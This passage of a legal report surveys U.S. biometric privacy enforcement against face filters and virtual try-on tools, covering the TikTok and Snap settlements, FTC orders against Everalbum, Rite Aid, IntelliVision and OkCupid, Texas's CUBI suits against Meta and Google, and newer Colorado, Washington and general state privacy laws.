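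In court filings, TikTok categorically denied collecting facial recognition data without authorisation. It did not defend itself by explaining that its effects locate features without identifying anyone. When it settled, a spokesperson said the company preferred to avoid "lengthy litigation," according to JURIST's *TikTok to pay $92M to settle 21 US class-action privacy lawsuits* (2021).

The timing suggests that TikTok settled for reasons beyond the strength of the claims. On 6 August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, to sell the US business within 45 days or face a ban. A week later TikTok and the plaintiffs agreed on the outline of a deal in a 13-hour mediation. Judge John Lee of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, who approved the settlement in *In re TikTok, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2022), observed that TikTok's motivation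 to settle had been at "an all-time high."

The $92 million fund covered an estimated 89 million people across the United States, including 1.4 million Illinois residents who had made videos there before 30 September 2021. Every claimant received one share, and those in the Illinois group received five more for their BIPA claims. Of 1,215,541 valid claims, 177,024 came from that group. Lee estimated in the opinion that most claimants would receive $27.19 and those in the Illinois group $163.13, so about 15% of the claimants would get half of the money.

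One objector compared the deal unfavourably with Facebook's, which came to $93.14 per class member, including those who did not file claims. Lee thought this was a poor comparison because Facebook had admitted using face recognition and disputed only whether that broke the law, whereas TikTok denied collecting the data. TikTok's terms of service also required users to arbitrate disputes individually. Both sides accepted that if a court enforced those terms, the claims would be practically worthless, because each user would have to pay for an expert to examine the software. The plaintiffs' own expert had inspected TikTok's source code during the settlement talks.

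TikTok's promise about face data was weak. The final judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois bars TikTok from using the app to collect or store biometric data "unless disclosed in the TikTok Privacy Policy." TikTok had already revised that policy in June 2021 to say that it may collect faceprints and voiceprints, according to Clifford Law Offices' *TikTok Settles Massive Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Privacy*. The promise adds little for Illinois users because BIPA requires a written release, not just a disclosure in a policy. TikTok also promised to delete videos it had uploaded from users who never saved or posted them, and to train its staff in privacy law.

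*Boone v. Snap Inc.* was more directly about filters. The plaintiffs alleged that Snapchat's "Lenses" and "Filters" collected biometric data without the consent BIPA requires. Snap replied that Lenses do not collect data that can identify a specific person. Its spokesperson told Input that the phone does all the processing and sends none of the data to Snap's servers. Biometric Update traces Snap's disputes under BIPA back to at least 2016. Snap's terms, like TikTok's, included an arbitration clause.

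The on-device defence is the safer of the two, because the other relies on an identification test that BIPA's list of identifiers does not expressly include. Both would have needed evidence about the software. Snap settled for $35 million in August 2022, without admitting a violation, before a court had ruled on either defence. By then the company had added a consent notice to the app for Illinois users.

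Anyone who had lived in Illinois and used Snapchat since 17 November 2015 could file a claim. Press reports at the time estimated payments of $58 to $117, and Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois Snapchat users reportedly begin receiving settlement money from lawsuit* reports that Snap's payments reached claimants the following year.

| | Fund | What the suit was about | Claims filed | Payment per claimant |
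|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | $650 million | Face recognition for tagging | 1,571,608 by mid-December 2020 | At least $345 |
| TikTok | $92 million | Face scans and other personal data | 1,215,541 valid, of which 177,024 from the Illinois group | Estimated $163.13 in the Illinois group, $27.19 for others |
| Google Photos | $100 million | Face recognition for sorting photos | More than 418,600 by 9 September 2022 | Estimated $142 |
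| Snap | $35 million | Lenses and filters | – | Estimated $58 to $117 |
| Instagram | $68.5 million | Face recognition | – | About $32 |

### No ruling on face tracking

None of these settlements resolved whether a filter that follows a face takes a "scan of face geometry." The TikTok judgment bars anyone from using the settlement as evidence that the claims were valid, and TikTok settled before any judge had ruled on a motion to dismiss the combined complaint. The amounts are also a poor guide to the strength of the claims, because TikTok paid to end many unrelated claims while under pressure to sell its US business, and Snap's $35 million may reflect the cost and risk of a trial as much as the merits.

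*Patel* is of limited help to filter users. The Ninth Circuit found a real injury because Facebook could use a stored template to recognise someone again. The maker of a filter that discards its coordinates at once cannot do that, so a federal court could find that its users suffered no concrete harm. Under *Rosenbach* they could still sue in an Illinois state court without showing such harm, and the company would have to argue about what its software measures.

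## 2019 to 2026: The Federal Trade Commission's cases on face data

While Illinois users were suing companies for scanning their faces without a written release, the FTC brought fewer cases, on different grounds. Congress has never passed a general law on biometric data, so the agency uses Section 5 of the FTC Act, which has banned unfair or deceptive practices since 1938 and applies to nearly every kind of business.

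### How Section 5 works

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. The *Policy Statement of the Federal Trade Commission on Biometric Information* (2023) warns that half-truths are deceptive too, for example when a company tells users one purpose for their biometric data and leaves out another important one.

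Under a test that Congress added to the FTC Act in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. A practice can be unfair even if the company made no misleading statement.

Section 5 exposes companies to much less financial risk than BIPA does. Users cannot sue under it, and the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation, a limit the agency has urged Congress to remove. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the provision the agency uses to seek injunctions in federal court does not let it recover money for consumers. The FTC typically obtains a 20-year order, and a company that breaks it can owe tens of thousands of dollars per violation.

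The agency's early advice did deal with virtual try-on. Its 2012 staff report on facial recognition gave the example of a shopper who uploads photos to a website to try on eyeglasses and later deletes her account. The staff wrote that the company should then discard the photos because it no longer needs them. They also advised companies to get express consent before using a face image in a way materially different from what they promised when collecting it. The report created no new duties.

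### Facebook and Everalbum

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking a 2012 FTC order that barred it from misrepresenting how much control users had over the privacy of their data. Most of the complaint was about other data, but one allegation concerned Tag Suggestions, the feature at the centre of the Illinois litigation. Facebook's April 2018 data policy update suggested that users would have to turn face recognition on, but it was on by default for tens of millions of people who still had the older Tag Suggestions setting.

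The new order requires Facebook to give clear notice of its use of face recognition, and to get express consent before any use that materially exceeds what it has told users. The order runs for 20 years from 2020. The FTC did not divide the $5 billion among its allegations, so no specific amount is tied to the face recognition claim.

Everalbum, a small California company, ran a photo storage app called Ever. In February 2017 it added a feature called Friends, which grouped users' photos by the faces in them, and turned it on for everyone. In May 2018 it began letting users in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the European Union choose whether to use it. The FTC alleged that other users could not turn it off until April 2019, although the company had been telling users since July 2018 that it would not apply face recognition unless they chose it. Everalbum evidently took the state laws seriously,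 even Washington's, which probably did not cover Friends because it excludes data generated from photographs. Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm* notes that Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, used the case to encourage more states to pass biometric laws.

Everalbum also used its users' photos to develop its own face recognition technology, which they had not signed up for. Between September 2017 and August 2019, it extracted millions of faces from the photos and combined them with public datasets to create four new datasets. It used the technology built from one of these in Friends and in services that it sold to businesses, though it did not share the users' photos with those customers. The company had also promised to delete the photos and videos of people who deactivated their accounts, but according to the FTC, it deleted none of them until at least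 October 2019.

The FTC treated the statements about consent and deletion as deception. Everalbum settled without admitting or denying the allegations and paid nothing. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which the commissioners made final in May 2021, set three deadlines:

- Within 30 days, Everalbum had to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts.
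- Within 90 days, it had to delete every "face embedding" made from the data of users who had not expressly consented. The order defines a face embedding as data "derived in whole or in part from an image of an individual's face."
- Also within 90 days, it had to delete any model or algorithm that it had developed, even in part, with biometric information from Ever's users.

For 20 years, Everalbum must also get express consent before it uses a user's biometric information to create a face embedding or train a face recognition model. It must state every purpose in the request, which must be separate from its privacy policy and terms of use.

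### Deleting the trained model

Chopra called the deletion of Everalbum's models an "important course correction." JOLT Digest's *Everalbum, Inc* explains that he was comparing it with the FTC's settlements with Facebook and with Google (over children's data), which had let both companies keep the algorithms they had developed. A company that deletes photos but keeps the model trained on them still has most of what it wanted from the photos. The FTC had required the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete algorithms in 2019, but Everalbum was the first face recognition company it required to delete its models.

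The FTC's order required Everalbum to delete models trained on any Ever user's photos, including those of users who had agreed to face recognition. This is probably because it is hard to remove some people's influence from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The remedy depends on the company's honesty, since Everalbum confirmed its compliance with a sworn statement.

The FTC used the remedy again in May 2023 against Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company. It alleged that Ring had let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos and had used videos to train algorithms without consent. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete videos and face embeddings it had obtained before 2018, and anything it had developed from those videos.

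### The 2023 policy statement

In the same month the commissioners voted 3–0 to adopt the policy statement on biometric information. It defines biometric information as data that "depict or describe" physical, biological or behavioural traits of an identified or identifiable person's body. The definition covers photographs of a face, which BIPA's list of identifiers excludes, and it also covers recordings of a person's voice or way of walking. Jenner & Block's *FTC Signals Greater Scrutiny of Biometric Information and Technologies* called the definition "very broad."

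The FTC's wording covers any technology that uses biometric information "for any purpose," which is wide enough to include a makeup filter. The technology does not have to identify anyone, and the FTC included software that estimates a person's age, sex or personality. But measurements taken from a photograph count as biometric information only to the extent that it would be reasonably possible to identify the person they came from.

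For a try-on tool, this means the camera image of the shopper's face is biometric information, but the 20 points around her lips may not be. But if the retailer stored the points under her account name, she would be easy to identify, and the FTC could argue that the points were biometric information too.

Two kinds of deception worried the commissioners. One was unsupported marketing, such as a claim that a system is unbiased or an accuracy figure that holds only for some groups. The other was false or incomplete statements about what a company collects and how it uses it. For unfairness they listed six practices that they would weigh:

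- failing to assess foreseeable harms before collecting biometric information
- failing to deal promptly with known or foreseeable risks
- collecting or using the information secretly or in ways people would not expect
- failing to check what suppliers and other third parties do with it
- failing to train the staff who handle it
- failing to keep monitoring the technology once it is in use

The fourth practice matters most to shops that license a try-on tool. The commissioners wanted companies to go beyond a contract and supervise, monitor or audit the supplier. They also warned that keeping biometric information without a legitimate business need raises the risk of harm, but unlike Illinois and Texas law, the statement sets no fixed deadline for deletion.

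The statement is not binding and creates no new rights, so the FTC still has to prove in each case that a company broke Section 5 or another law. In practice, it helps predict what the agency will investigate, though that depends on who runs the agency.

### Rite Aid and IntelliVision

The FTC applied much of the list to Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, in December 2023. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid had used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. According to the complaint, it filled the database with poor-quality images, did not test the system's accuracy and did not tell customers that it was using face recognition. The system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed customers, searched them, ordered them out or called the police. Rite Aid disputed the allegations.

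The FTC's case against Rite Aid was based on unfairness. The injury was plain, since customers who had done nothing wrong were accused in public, and they could not avoid a system they did not know about. Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* reports that Rite Aid also allegedly failed to assess whether the technology would disproportionately harm people because of their race, sex or other characteristics. The FTC also charged Rite Aid with violating a 2010 data security order.

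The settlement bans Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for security or surveillance in shops and on online retail platforms. Rite Aid had to delete the photos and videos it had used, and the data, models and algorithms derived from them. If it later uses another biometric surveillance system, it must tell customers clearly and delete the biometric information within five years.

The Rite Aid order covers only systems used "in whole or in part for a Security or Surveillance Purpose," according to the FTC, so Rite Aid could have offered a lipstick try-on during the ban. The order's definition of consent is more widely useful. Under it, a company may not infer consent because someone hovered over, muted, paused or closed a piece of content, or obtain consent through a screen that undermines the user's ability to choose.

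The FTC's case against IntelliVision, which sold face recognition software for home security products, concerned deceptive marketing. The FTC alleged in December 2024 that the company lacked adequate evidence for its claims that the software was free of racial and gender bias and was among the most accurate on the market. It also alleged that IntelliVision had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them, not on millions of faces as the company had said. Under an order that the FTC made final in January 2025, IntelliVision may not misrepresent the software's accuracy or its performance across groups, and must support such claims with competent testing. The order lasts 20 years and does not require the company to delete the software.

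Andrew Ferguson, who became FTC chairman that month, had voted for the complaint but wrote separately that he was not endorsing any one definition of bias. In his view, a company that uses the word loosely is responsible for how customers understand it.

### OkCupid's photos

The most recent case goes back to September 2014, when the chief executive of Clarifai, an artificial intelligence company, emailed one of the founders of the dating site OkCupid to ask for large sets of its users' photos. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, filed on 30 March 2026, OkCupid handed over nearly three million photos, along with users' demographic and location information, without charging for them or limiting their use.

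OkCupid's privacy policy said it shared personal information only with certain kinds of recipients, such as service providers, or after giving users a chance to opt out. Clarifai was not one of those recipients, and users got no chance to opt out. When The New York Times reported in 2019 that Clarifai had used OkCupid photos to build software that estimates age, sex and race, OkCupid denied having released users' information. The FTC had to go to court to make the company hand over documents.

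The complaint's single count alleges deception over the broken privacy policy. It does not allege that Clarifai trained anything on the photos, and Clarifai is not a defendant. The defendants, Match Group Americas and the company that runs OkCupid, neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

The defendants in the FTC's OkCupid case agreed to the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), which bars them from misrepresenting how OkCupid collects, uses, shares or protects personal information. The order does not require them to pay money, obtain consent or delete anything. It refers to "photos or videos" but, unlike the Everalbum order, does not mention biometric information. The Everalbum order, issued five years earlier, also required the company to destroy models built from its users' faces, while the OkCupid order left in place anything Clarifai had made from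 OkCupid photos.

| | FTC's theory | Consent required | Deletion required | Payment | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (2019) | Broken 2012 order, through deception | Before new uses of face recognition | No trained models | $5 billion for all allegations | 20 years |
| Everalbum (2021) | Deception | Before making face embeddings or training face recognition | Photos, embeddings and models | None | 20 years |
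| Rite Aid (2023) | Unfairness; broken 2010 order | Notice of surveillance systems | Photos, data and models | None | 20 years, with a 5-year ban |
| IntelliVision (2025) | Deception | None | None | None | 20 years |
| OkCupid (2026) | Deception | None | None | None | 20 years after the court enters it |

### What the FTC has given up since 2025

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to review its past orders and try to change any that "unduly burden" AI innovation, according to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. That December, the agency set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing service.

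On 7 August 2026 the FTC's commissioners gave up disparate-impact claims, which allege that a neutral practice harms one group more than others, without any proof of intent. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* also rules out all other discrimination claims under Section 5, on the ground that Congress never wrote such a claim into it. At the same time, the FTC eased the obligations of two car dealership groups, Napleton and Passport, and of a person formerly associated with a third, Coulter, but it did not ease Rite Aid's.

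The change still weakens part of the 2023 biometric statement, in which the commissioners cited the Passport complaint as their example of discrimination that is unfair under Section 5. The FTC would now struggle to charge a company merely because its face software fails more often for Black users. It could still charge a company that falsely advertised equal performance, as in the IntelliVision case, or one whose errors led to false accusations, as at Rite Aid. Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims* notes that a future FTC could reverse the policy without going through rulemaking.

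In September the agency withdrew a 2021 statement that had told health apps to notify users of data breaches (Johnson, 2026, *FTC rescinds policy requiring health apps to notify customers after a breach*). The FTC's *Rescission of Policy Statement* applies only to that document, not to the biometric statement. In July 2026 the FTC's announcement of the biometric statement was still online with no notice of withdrawal, and there is no sign that the agency has rescinded the statement since.

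The FTC's biometric policy statement may not last. Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya, the three commissioners who adopted it, have left. Two of the reasons the FTC gave for dropping its health-app statement, the president's deregulatory agenda and a policy of avoiding unnecessary guidance, would apply equally to the biometric one, and the agency said each reason was sufficient by itself. Companies would gain little from a withdrawal, however, because Section 5 would still apply to the same conduct.

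### Children's faces and age checks

The FTC has more power over face data from children under 13. Its rule under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires a service that is aimed at children, or that knows it is dealing with a child, to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information, which has included photos and videos showing a child since 2013. Under the rule, the agency can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, even for a first violation.

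The FTC amended the COPPA Rule's definition of personal information to include biometric identifiers that "can be used for the automated or semi-automated recognition of an individual," such as facial templates and faceprints. The amendments took effect in June 2025, with most compliance due by April 2026. The FTC had also proposed covering data derived from a child's face, but dropped this from the final rule. A landmark mesh in a children's filter therefore falls under the new category only if it could be used to recognise the child.

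The video itself is covered either way if the app sends it to a server. If the filter runs entirely on the phone and transmits nothing, the company has a good argument that it has not collected anything. A company that collects children's data must now publish a written retention policy and cannot keep the data indefinitely.

Age checks conflicted with this rule because a service that estimates age from a selfie has to collect an image of the user's face before it knows whether the user is a child. In February 2026 the FTC said it would not enforce the parental consent requirement against general-audience and mixed-audience services that collect personal information solely to determine age. To qualify, a service must give clear notice, protect the data, delete it promptly after the check and use it for nothing else. An app that kept the selfie from an age check to improve its filters could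 not rely on this policy.

### The orders applied to a lipstick try-on

No FTC case over face data has involved a filter or a virtual try-on tool. The closest precedents concern photo storage, surveillance and dating, so their implications for try-on tools have to be inferred from their wording and reasoning.

The retailer in the three-state lipstick example, which shows no notice and keeps no coordinates, has probably not violated Section 5. It made no false promise, a shopper who uses a camera to try on lipstick expects the software to find her lips, and she has suffered no obvious injury.

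A retailer's false claim that everything stays on the phone is deceptive even if the retailer did not know that its supplier's code uploaded the video. Keeping uploaded selfies after promising to delete them would repeat what Everalbum did. Advertising that the tool matches every skin tone equally well, without testing it, would risk the same charge the FTC brought over IntelliVision's claims about bias.

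Training a model on shoppers' faces without telling them carries the largest risk for a supplier. If the model serves dozens of retailers, an order to delete it could cost far more than a fine. The OkCupid settlement suggests that the current FTC is less inclined to demand deletion, but the agency has not renounced it as a remedy.

An order like Everalbum's would also require a try-on company to give shoppers a separate notice of every purpose for their data and get their express consent, because the order's definition of a face embedding is broad enough to include lip coordinates. Unlike BIPA, the order would not require the company to state how long it keeps the data. The order's wording favours the broad reading of "face embedding", but a company could argue for a narrower one, since the FTC's announcement described embeddings as data usable for face recognition and the complaint, which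 the parties may use to interpret the order, was about face recognition.

Two of the biggest filter makers, Meta and Snap, are already under FTC orders. Meta's order covers Instagram as well as Facebook, though its face recognition terms probably do not apply to an effect that only tracks a face. Snap settled with the FTC in 2014 over claims that Snapchat messages disappeared, a year before the app introduced Lenses. Until 2034, its order bars it from misrepresenting how it protects users' information. If Snap's claim that Lenses send no face data to its servers were false, the FTC could seek civil penalties immediately, which it could not do against a new company that made the same false claim.

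## 2022 to 2026: Texas sues Meta and Google, and more states legislate

Texas brought its first case under CUBI on 14 February 2022, more than twelve years after the statute took its present form. The lawyers filing one BIPA class action after another in Illinois could not sue under CUBI. Some companies had come to see the statute as a "paper tiger," according to the law firm ZwillGen's account of the case, *Don't Mess With Texas* (2024).

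By 2022 the Illinois litigation had made public how Facebook's Tag Suggestions worked and had ended in a $650 million settlement. Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, which has more than twice as many people as Illinois, then sued Facebook's parent company, Meta. He hired two private law firms, whose fees later came out of Texas's settlement with Meta. He filed the suit on the first day of early voting in a primary in which he was seeking re-election, according to Law & Crime's *Texas AG Files Lawsuit Against Meta*.

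### What Texas alleged

Paxton's petition, filed in Harrison County, Texas, alleged that Meta captured biometric identifiers illegally, used them without consent, failed to destroy them in time, and misled Texans about what it was doing, according to Clifford Chance's *Texas AG Sues Meta (fka Facebook) Over Biometric Data Collection and Use* (2022). The last claim relied on the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a general consumer protection law.

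The core facts were the same as in Illinois, but Texas also alleged that Meta had used Texans' faces to train DeepFace, Meta's face recognition program. Texas further alleged that Meta had taken face data from Instagram photos after promising users that it would not use face recognition there, and that it had captured the faces of people who had no account.

The allegation about people without accounts is the hardest for a company to answer. CUBI requires consent from the individual whose face a company captures, and someone who uploads a group photo cannot consent for everyone else in it. The Google Photos settlement in Illinois raised the same problem, but Facebook's did not because its class contained only Facebook users. Any effect that tracks every face in view also raises it. If two friends use a dog-ears filter together on one phone, only the phone's owner has seen a consent screen.

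The Deceptive Trade Practices Act allows a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, on top of CUBI's $25,000. Texas alleged in its petition that Facebook had captured Texans' identifiers "billions of times," according to Michigan Public (2022), but gave no exact number. CUBI does not define what counts as one violation, so violations could be counted per person, per photo, or per face in each photo.

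The maximum penalty depends heavily on how violations are counted. About 20.5 million Texans used Facebook in 2021. One violation for each of them would carry a maximum CUBI penalty of $512.5 billion, consistent with Paxton's estimate of hundreds of billions. One billion violations would carry a maximum of $25 trillion, close to the annual output of the US economy at the time. No court would have awarded that much, and the statute lets a judge set a lower penalty, but the potential liability gave Meta a strong reason to avoid a jury trial in Texas.

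Meta called the claims meritless and argued that CUBI was unconstitutional. It said it had been clear with users about Tag Suggestions and had complied with CUBI, according to Biometric Update's *Meta’s $1.4B settlement in Texas biometric data privacy lawsuit approved*. When they settled, the two sides were still fighting over whether Mark Zuckerberg had to testify.

### Meta turns off its effects

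In the second week of May 2022, Meta disabled augmented reality effects on Facebook, Messenger, Instagram and its Portal video devices for users in Texas and Illinois. Users who tried to open one saw a message calling it "temporarily unavailable," according to Axios' *Meta to disable AR filters in Texas, Illinois* (2022). Meta removed 3D overlays that changed a person's appearance or added things like hats, beards and dog snouts. It kept filters that only changed a picture's lighting or colour, which do not need to find a face (The Texas Tribune's *A Ken Paxton lawsuit is why Texans can’t access some face filters* (2022)).

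Snopes' *Did Texas Ban Instagram Filters?* explained that Texas had not banned the filters. The lawsuit was mainly about photo tagging, though Paxton also alleged that Meta used data from filters to improve its face-tracking software, which Meta denied. Meta said it was acting to prevent "meritless and distracting litigation" and that its effects were "not facial recognition or any technology covered by the Texas and Illinois laws" and did not identify anyone.

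The legal conclusion in that statement does not follow from its description of the software, even if the description is accurate, because neither law uses the term "facial recognition" to define what it covers. CUBI covers a "record" of face geometry, and BIPA covers a "scan" of it. Meta needed to show that a filter placing a dog's nose on a moving face produces neither.

The effects returned to Texas about a week later with a consent prompt. Instagram users who tried one first saw a request to let the camera "position effects on your face, eyes and hands." According to the prompt, the technology was not facial recognition and Instagram did not use the information to identify the user, KTRH (2022) reported. Users could withdraw permission in the app's settings.

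This let Meta collect consent while denying that it needed any. The prompt puts the company in a good position under CUBI, which requires notice and consent but does not prescribe a form for either. BIPA is stricter. The wording KTRH reported gives a purpose but not how long Meta keeps the data, which BIPA requires if the data is a scan of face geometry. The prompt also does not obtain consent from a second person in the frame.

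### The $1.4 billion settlement

Meta and Texas reached a provisional deal at the end of May 2024 and filed the final terms on 30 July. The court entered the agreed judgment the same day, according to Vinson & Elkins' *Texas Biometrics Case Highlights Need for Consent*. Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion without admitting a violation. The Texas Attorney General's Office called this the largest settlement ever obtained by a single state.

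Meta's first payment to Texas was $500 million, followed by $225 million a year from 2025 to 2028. Swift (2024), in *Meta's $1.4 billion settlement with Texas includes biometric safe harbor*, found in the settlement document that up to $225 million of the first payment was for the state's outside lawyers and $3 million of each later payment is for other legal fees. The state keeps the rest. The Texas terms include no payments to the people whose faces Meta had measured, whereas Illinois users received cheques from Facebook.

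The settlement is large but far below the theoretical maximum, since it equals the top CUBI penalty for just 56,000 violations. Divided among 20.5 million Texan users, it comes to about $68 each, less than the $93.14 per class member that Facebook paid in Illinois.

The settlement resolved all the state's claims over Meta's collection and use of biometric data up to that date, which seems broad enough to cover face effects as well as photo tagging. The judgment also bars Meta from breaking CUBI or the deceptive practices law in relation to biometric data. Meta had already shut down Tag Suggestions in 2021, so the judgment did not have to stop it.

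The judgment gives Meta an unusual advantage with new products. Meta may choose to tell the attorney general about a planned or current activity that could fall under the state's biometric laws, and the state then has 30 days to respond. If the state does not object, it cannot later sue Meta over that activity unless circumstances materially change or Meta's description proves false or misleading. If it does object, the two sides have 60 days to work out a solution.

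The settlement also gives Meta some protection for activities it does not disclose to Texas. Before suing over one, Texas must explain in writing how Meta broke the law and then spend 60 days trying to reach an agreement, according to a clause quoted in *Meta Settles Texas Biometric Data Lawsuit for $1.4 Billion* (Hendrix, 2024). Meta could therefore launch a new face effect in Texas knowing that it would get two months' warning of any lawsuit. Snap, TikTok and the suppliers of try-on tools have no such agreement.

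The procedure also covers the training of AI models. If Meta follows it, Texas cannot later argue that a model is illegal to use because of the images Meta processed to train it. Paxton's petition had asked the court to make Meta destroy its face recognition algorithms, much as the FTC had required of Everalbum a year earlier. None of the terms described by Swift, ZwillGen or Vinson & Elkins requires Meta to destroy them.

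### Google's $1.375 billion and its biometric part

Texas filed its second CUBI case, against Google, in October 2022 over the Face Grouping feature in Google Photos, the Face Match feature on the Nest Hub Max home display, and the voice recognition in Google's assistant. The petition alleged violations since at least 2015. JURIST's *Texas AG sues Google over collection of facial and vocal recognition data* (2022) quoted the state's complaint that "the three-year-olds, the bystanders, and grandma never consented."

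Google replied that only the user can see how Google Photos groups faces, that the user can turn the grouping off, and that Face Match is off by default (The Texas Tribune's *Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sues Google for compiling Texans’ biometric data* (2022)). Keeping the groups private does not answer the complaint, because CUBI applies when a company captures an identifier, regardless of who sees the result. The Face Match default is a better defence because it suggests that the person who turned the feature on agreed to it, but it does not show that anyone in that person's photo library agreed to Face Grouping.

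On 9 May 2025 Google agreed in principle to pay Texas $1.375 billion, and it signed the agreement on 31 October. The payment settled two lawsuits, only one of which concerned biometric data, so it is not directly comparable with Meta's settlement, although headlines often compared the two. The other lawsuit, brought under the deceptive practices law, accused Google of misleading Texans about how it tracked their location and what it collected while they browsed in Chrome's Incognito mode, according to Bracewell (2025). Google and Texas have not published a breakdown, so the amount paid for the biometric claims is not public. The $100 million Illinois settlement over Google Photos is the only figure for Face Grouping alone.

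Google had won lower-court rulings in both Texas cases earlier in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google to pay Texas $1.4B to end privacy cases* (2025). An appeals court had dismissed the location claims, and the state had appealed to the Texas Supreme Court. Because Google was ahead in court when it agreed to pay $1.4 billion, the settlement is better evidence of the size of the possible penalties than of the strength of the claims.

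Bloomberg Law's *Google to Pay Texas $1.4 Billion to End Privacy Cases* (2025) reported that Google described the deal as settling "a raft of old claims" about policies it had since changed. Google admitted no wrongdoing and said the deal did not require any new changes to its products. Like the Meta case, it ended without a ruling on what counts as a record of face geometry.

### Texas rewrites CUBI for artificial intelligence

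In June 2025 Texas passed the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, a general law on AI that also amended CUBI. The changes took effect on 1 January 2026.

Under one of them, a company may not treat a person as informed, or as having consented, merely because a picture containing that person's biometric identifiers is on the internet or otherwise public, unless the person made the picture public. A company therefore cannot treat a friend's holiday album as permission to measure the faces in it. If a woman posts her own selfie, the company can argue that she has consented, but the amendment does not state that posting a selfie amounts to consent.

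The other change matters much more for filters. CUBI no longer applies to the training, processing or storage of biometric identifiers involved in developing, training, evaluating, distributing or "otherwise offering" AI models or systems, unless someone uses the system to uniquely identify a specific individual. The AI law defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or content. A neural network that finds the edges of a shopper's lips fits that definition.

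A company that offers a lipstick try-on in Texas can now argue that CUBI does not apply to it, even if a full face mesh is a record of face geometry. The Texas legislature wrote into the statute the kind of identification test that the Illinois companies had wanted. An attorney general could still argue that the exemption is meant for companies that build and sell AI models, not for shops that use a try-on tool to sell lipstick. The word "offering" makes that argument difficult, though no court appears to have ruled on it.

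If a company captures a biometric identifier to train an AI system and later uses it for a commercial purpose outside Texas's exemptions, CUBI's rules on possession and destruction apply, along with its penalties. These would cover a try-on supplier that trained its software on customers' faces and then used those faces to recognise returning shoppers. Texas also exempted AI used for security and fraud prevention.

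### Colorado, Washington and the general privacy laws

Colorado, by contrast, amended the Colorado Privacy Act in 2024 to add duties for biometric data, which took effect on 1 July 2025. These duties apply even to companies too small for the rest of the act to cover. The amendment defines a biometric identifier as data produced by measuring a person's characteristics that *can be* processed to uniquely identify that person, and names facial geometry, facial maps and facial templates as examples.

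This test covers data that a company could use to identify someone, whether or not it does. Twenty points around the lips probably do not meet it. A mesh of 468 points is harder to call, because a company would need evidence about how well such a mesh distinguishes people. Colorado also excludes data generated from photos and video unless a company uses it for identification. But that exclusion is in the separate definition of "biometric data," and the main notice duties apply to identifiers, so a filter maker should not rely on it.

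A company covered by the Colorado amendment must tell people what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get their consent. It must also have a written policy with a retention schedule. It must delete an identifier once the original purpose is met, 24 months after the person's last interaction with the company, or within 45 days of deciding it no longer needs the identifier, whichever comes first. These duties resemble BIPA's, but only the attorney general and district attorneys can enforce them.

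Washington's 2017 biometric law excluded data generated from photographs and video. In 2023 the state passed the My Health My Data Act, which applies to most businesses from March 2024. The act protects "consumer health data," which includes biometric data even when it contains no information about anyone's health. Biometric data must identify a consumer, alone or in combination with other data, but the act's examples include face images from which someone could extract an identifying template.

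By that example, an ordinary selfie could count. A try-on tool that uploads a photo to a server is therefore more exposed under the newer Washington law than one that sends only lip coordinates, because software can extract a face template from a clear photo but not from a lip outline. The act lets a company collect such data without consent if it needs the data to provide a product or service the consumer requested. A shopper who taps "try on" has requested the service, so the retailer can probably process her photo to show her the lipstick. It would need her consent to keep the photo for training, and separate consent to share it with others for purposes beyond the try-on. The attorney general and individuals can both enforce the act, but an individual must show an injury to business or property, which few try-on users could do.

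Many states also regulate biometric data through general privacy laws. ZwillGen counted 21 such laws in July 2024, including some not yet in force, and all of them treat biometric data as sensitive. In most of these states, a company must get opt-in consent before processing sensitive data. California instead lets people limit how companies use it, while Utah and Iowa require notice and a chance to opt out.

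The opt-in rule rarely affects filters because of how these laws define biometric data. Virginia's law, which many other states copied, covers only data used to identify a specific person and excludes photos, videos and data generated from them. Texas adopted nearly the same definition in its general privacy law, in force since July 2024. Maryland's broader law, in force since October 2025, covers measurements that *can be* used to authenticate a person's identity.

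| | In force | When face data counts | Consent | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, CUBI as amended | January 2026 | A record of face geometry captured for a commercial purpose; AI systems exempt unless used to identify a specific person | Notice and consent before capture | Attorney general |
| Colorado, biometric amendment | July 2025 | Measurements that can be processed to identify someone uniquely | Notice of purpose and duration, then consent | Attorney general, district attorneys |
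| Washington, My Health My Data Act | March 2024 for most businesses | Data that identifies a consumer; examples include face images that could yield a template | Needed unless the data is necessary for a service the consumer requested | Attorney general, and individuals who show injury |
| Virginia, and similar general laws | From 2023 | Data used to identify a specific person; data from photos and video excluded | Opt-in | Attorney general |

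### Attorneys general and filters in 2025 and 2026

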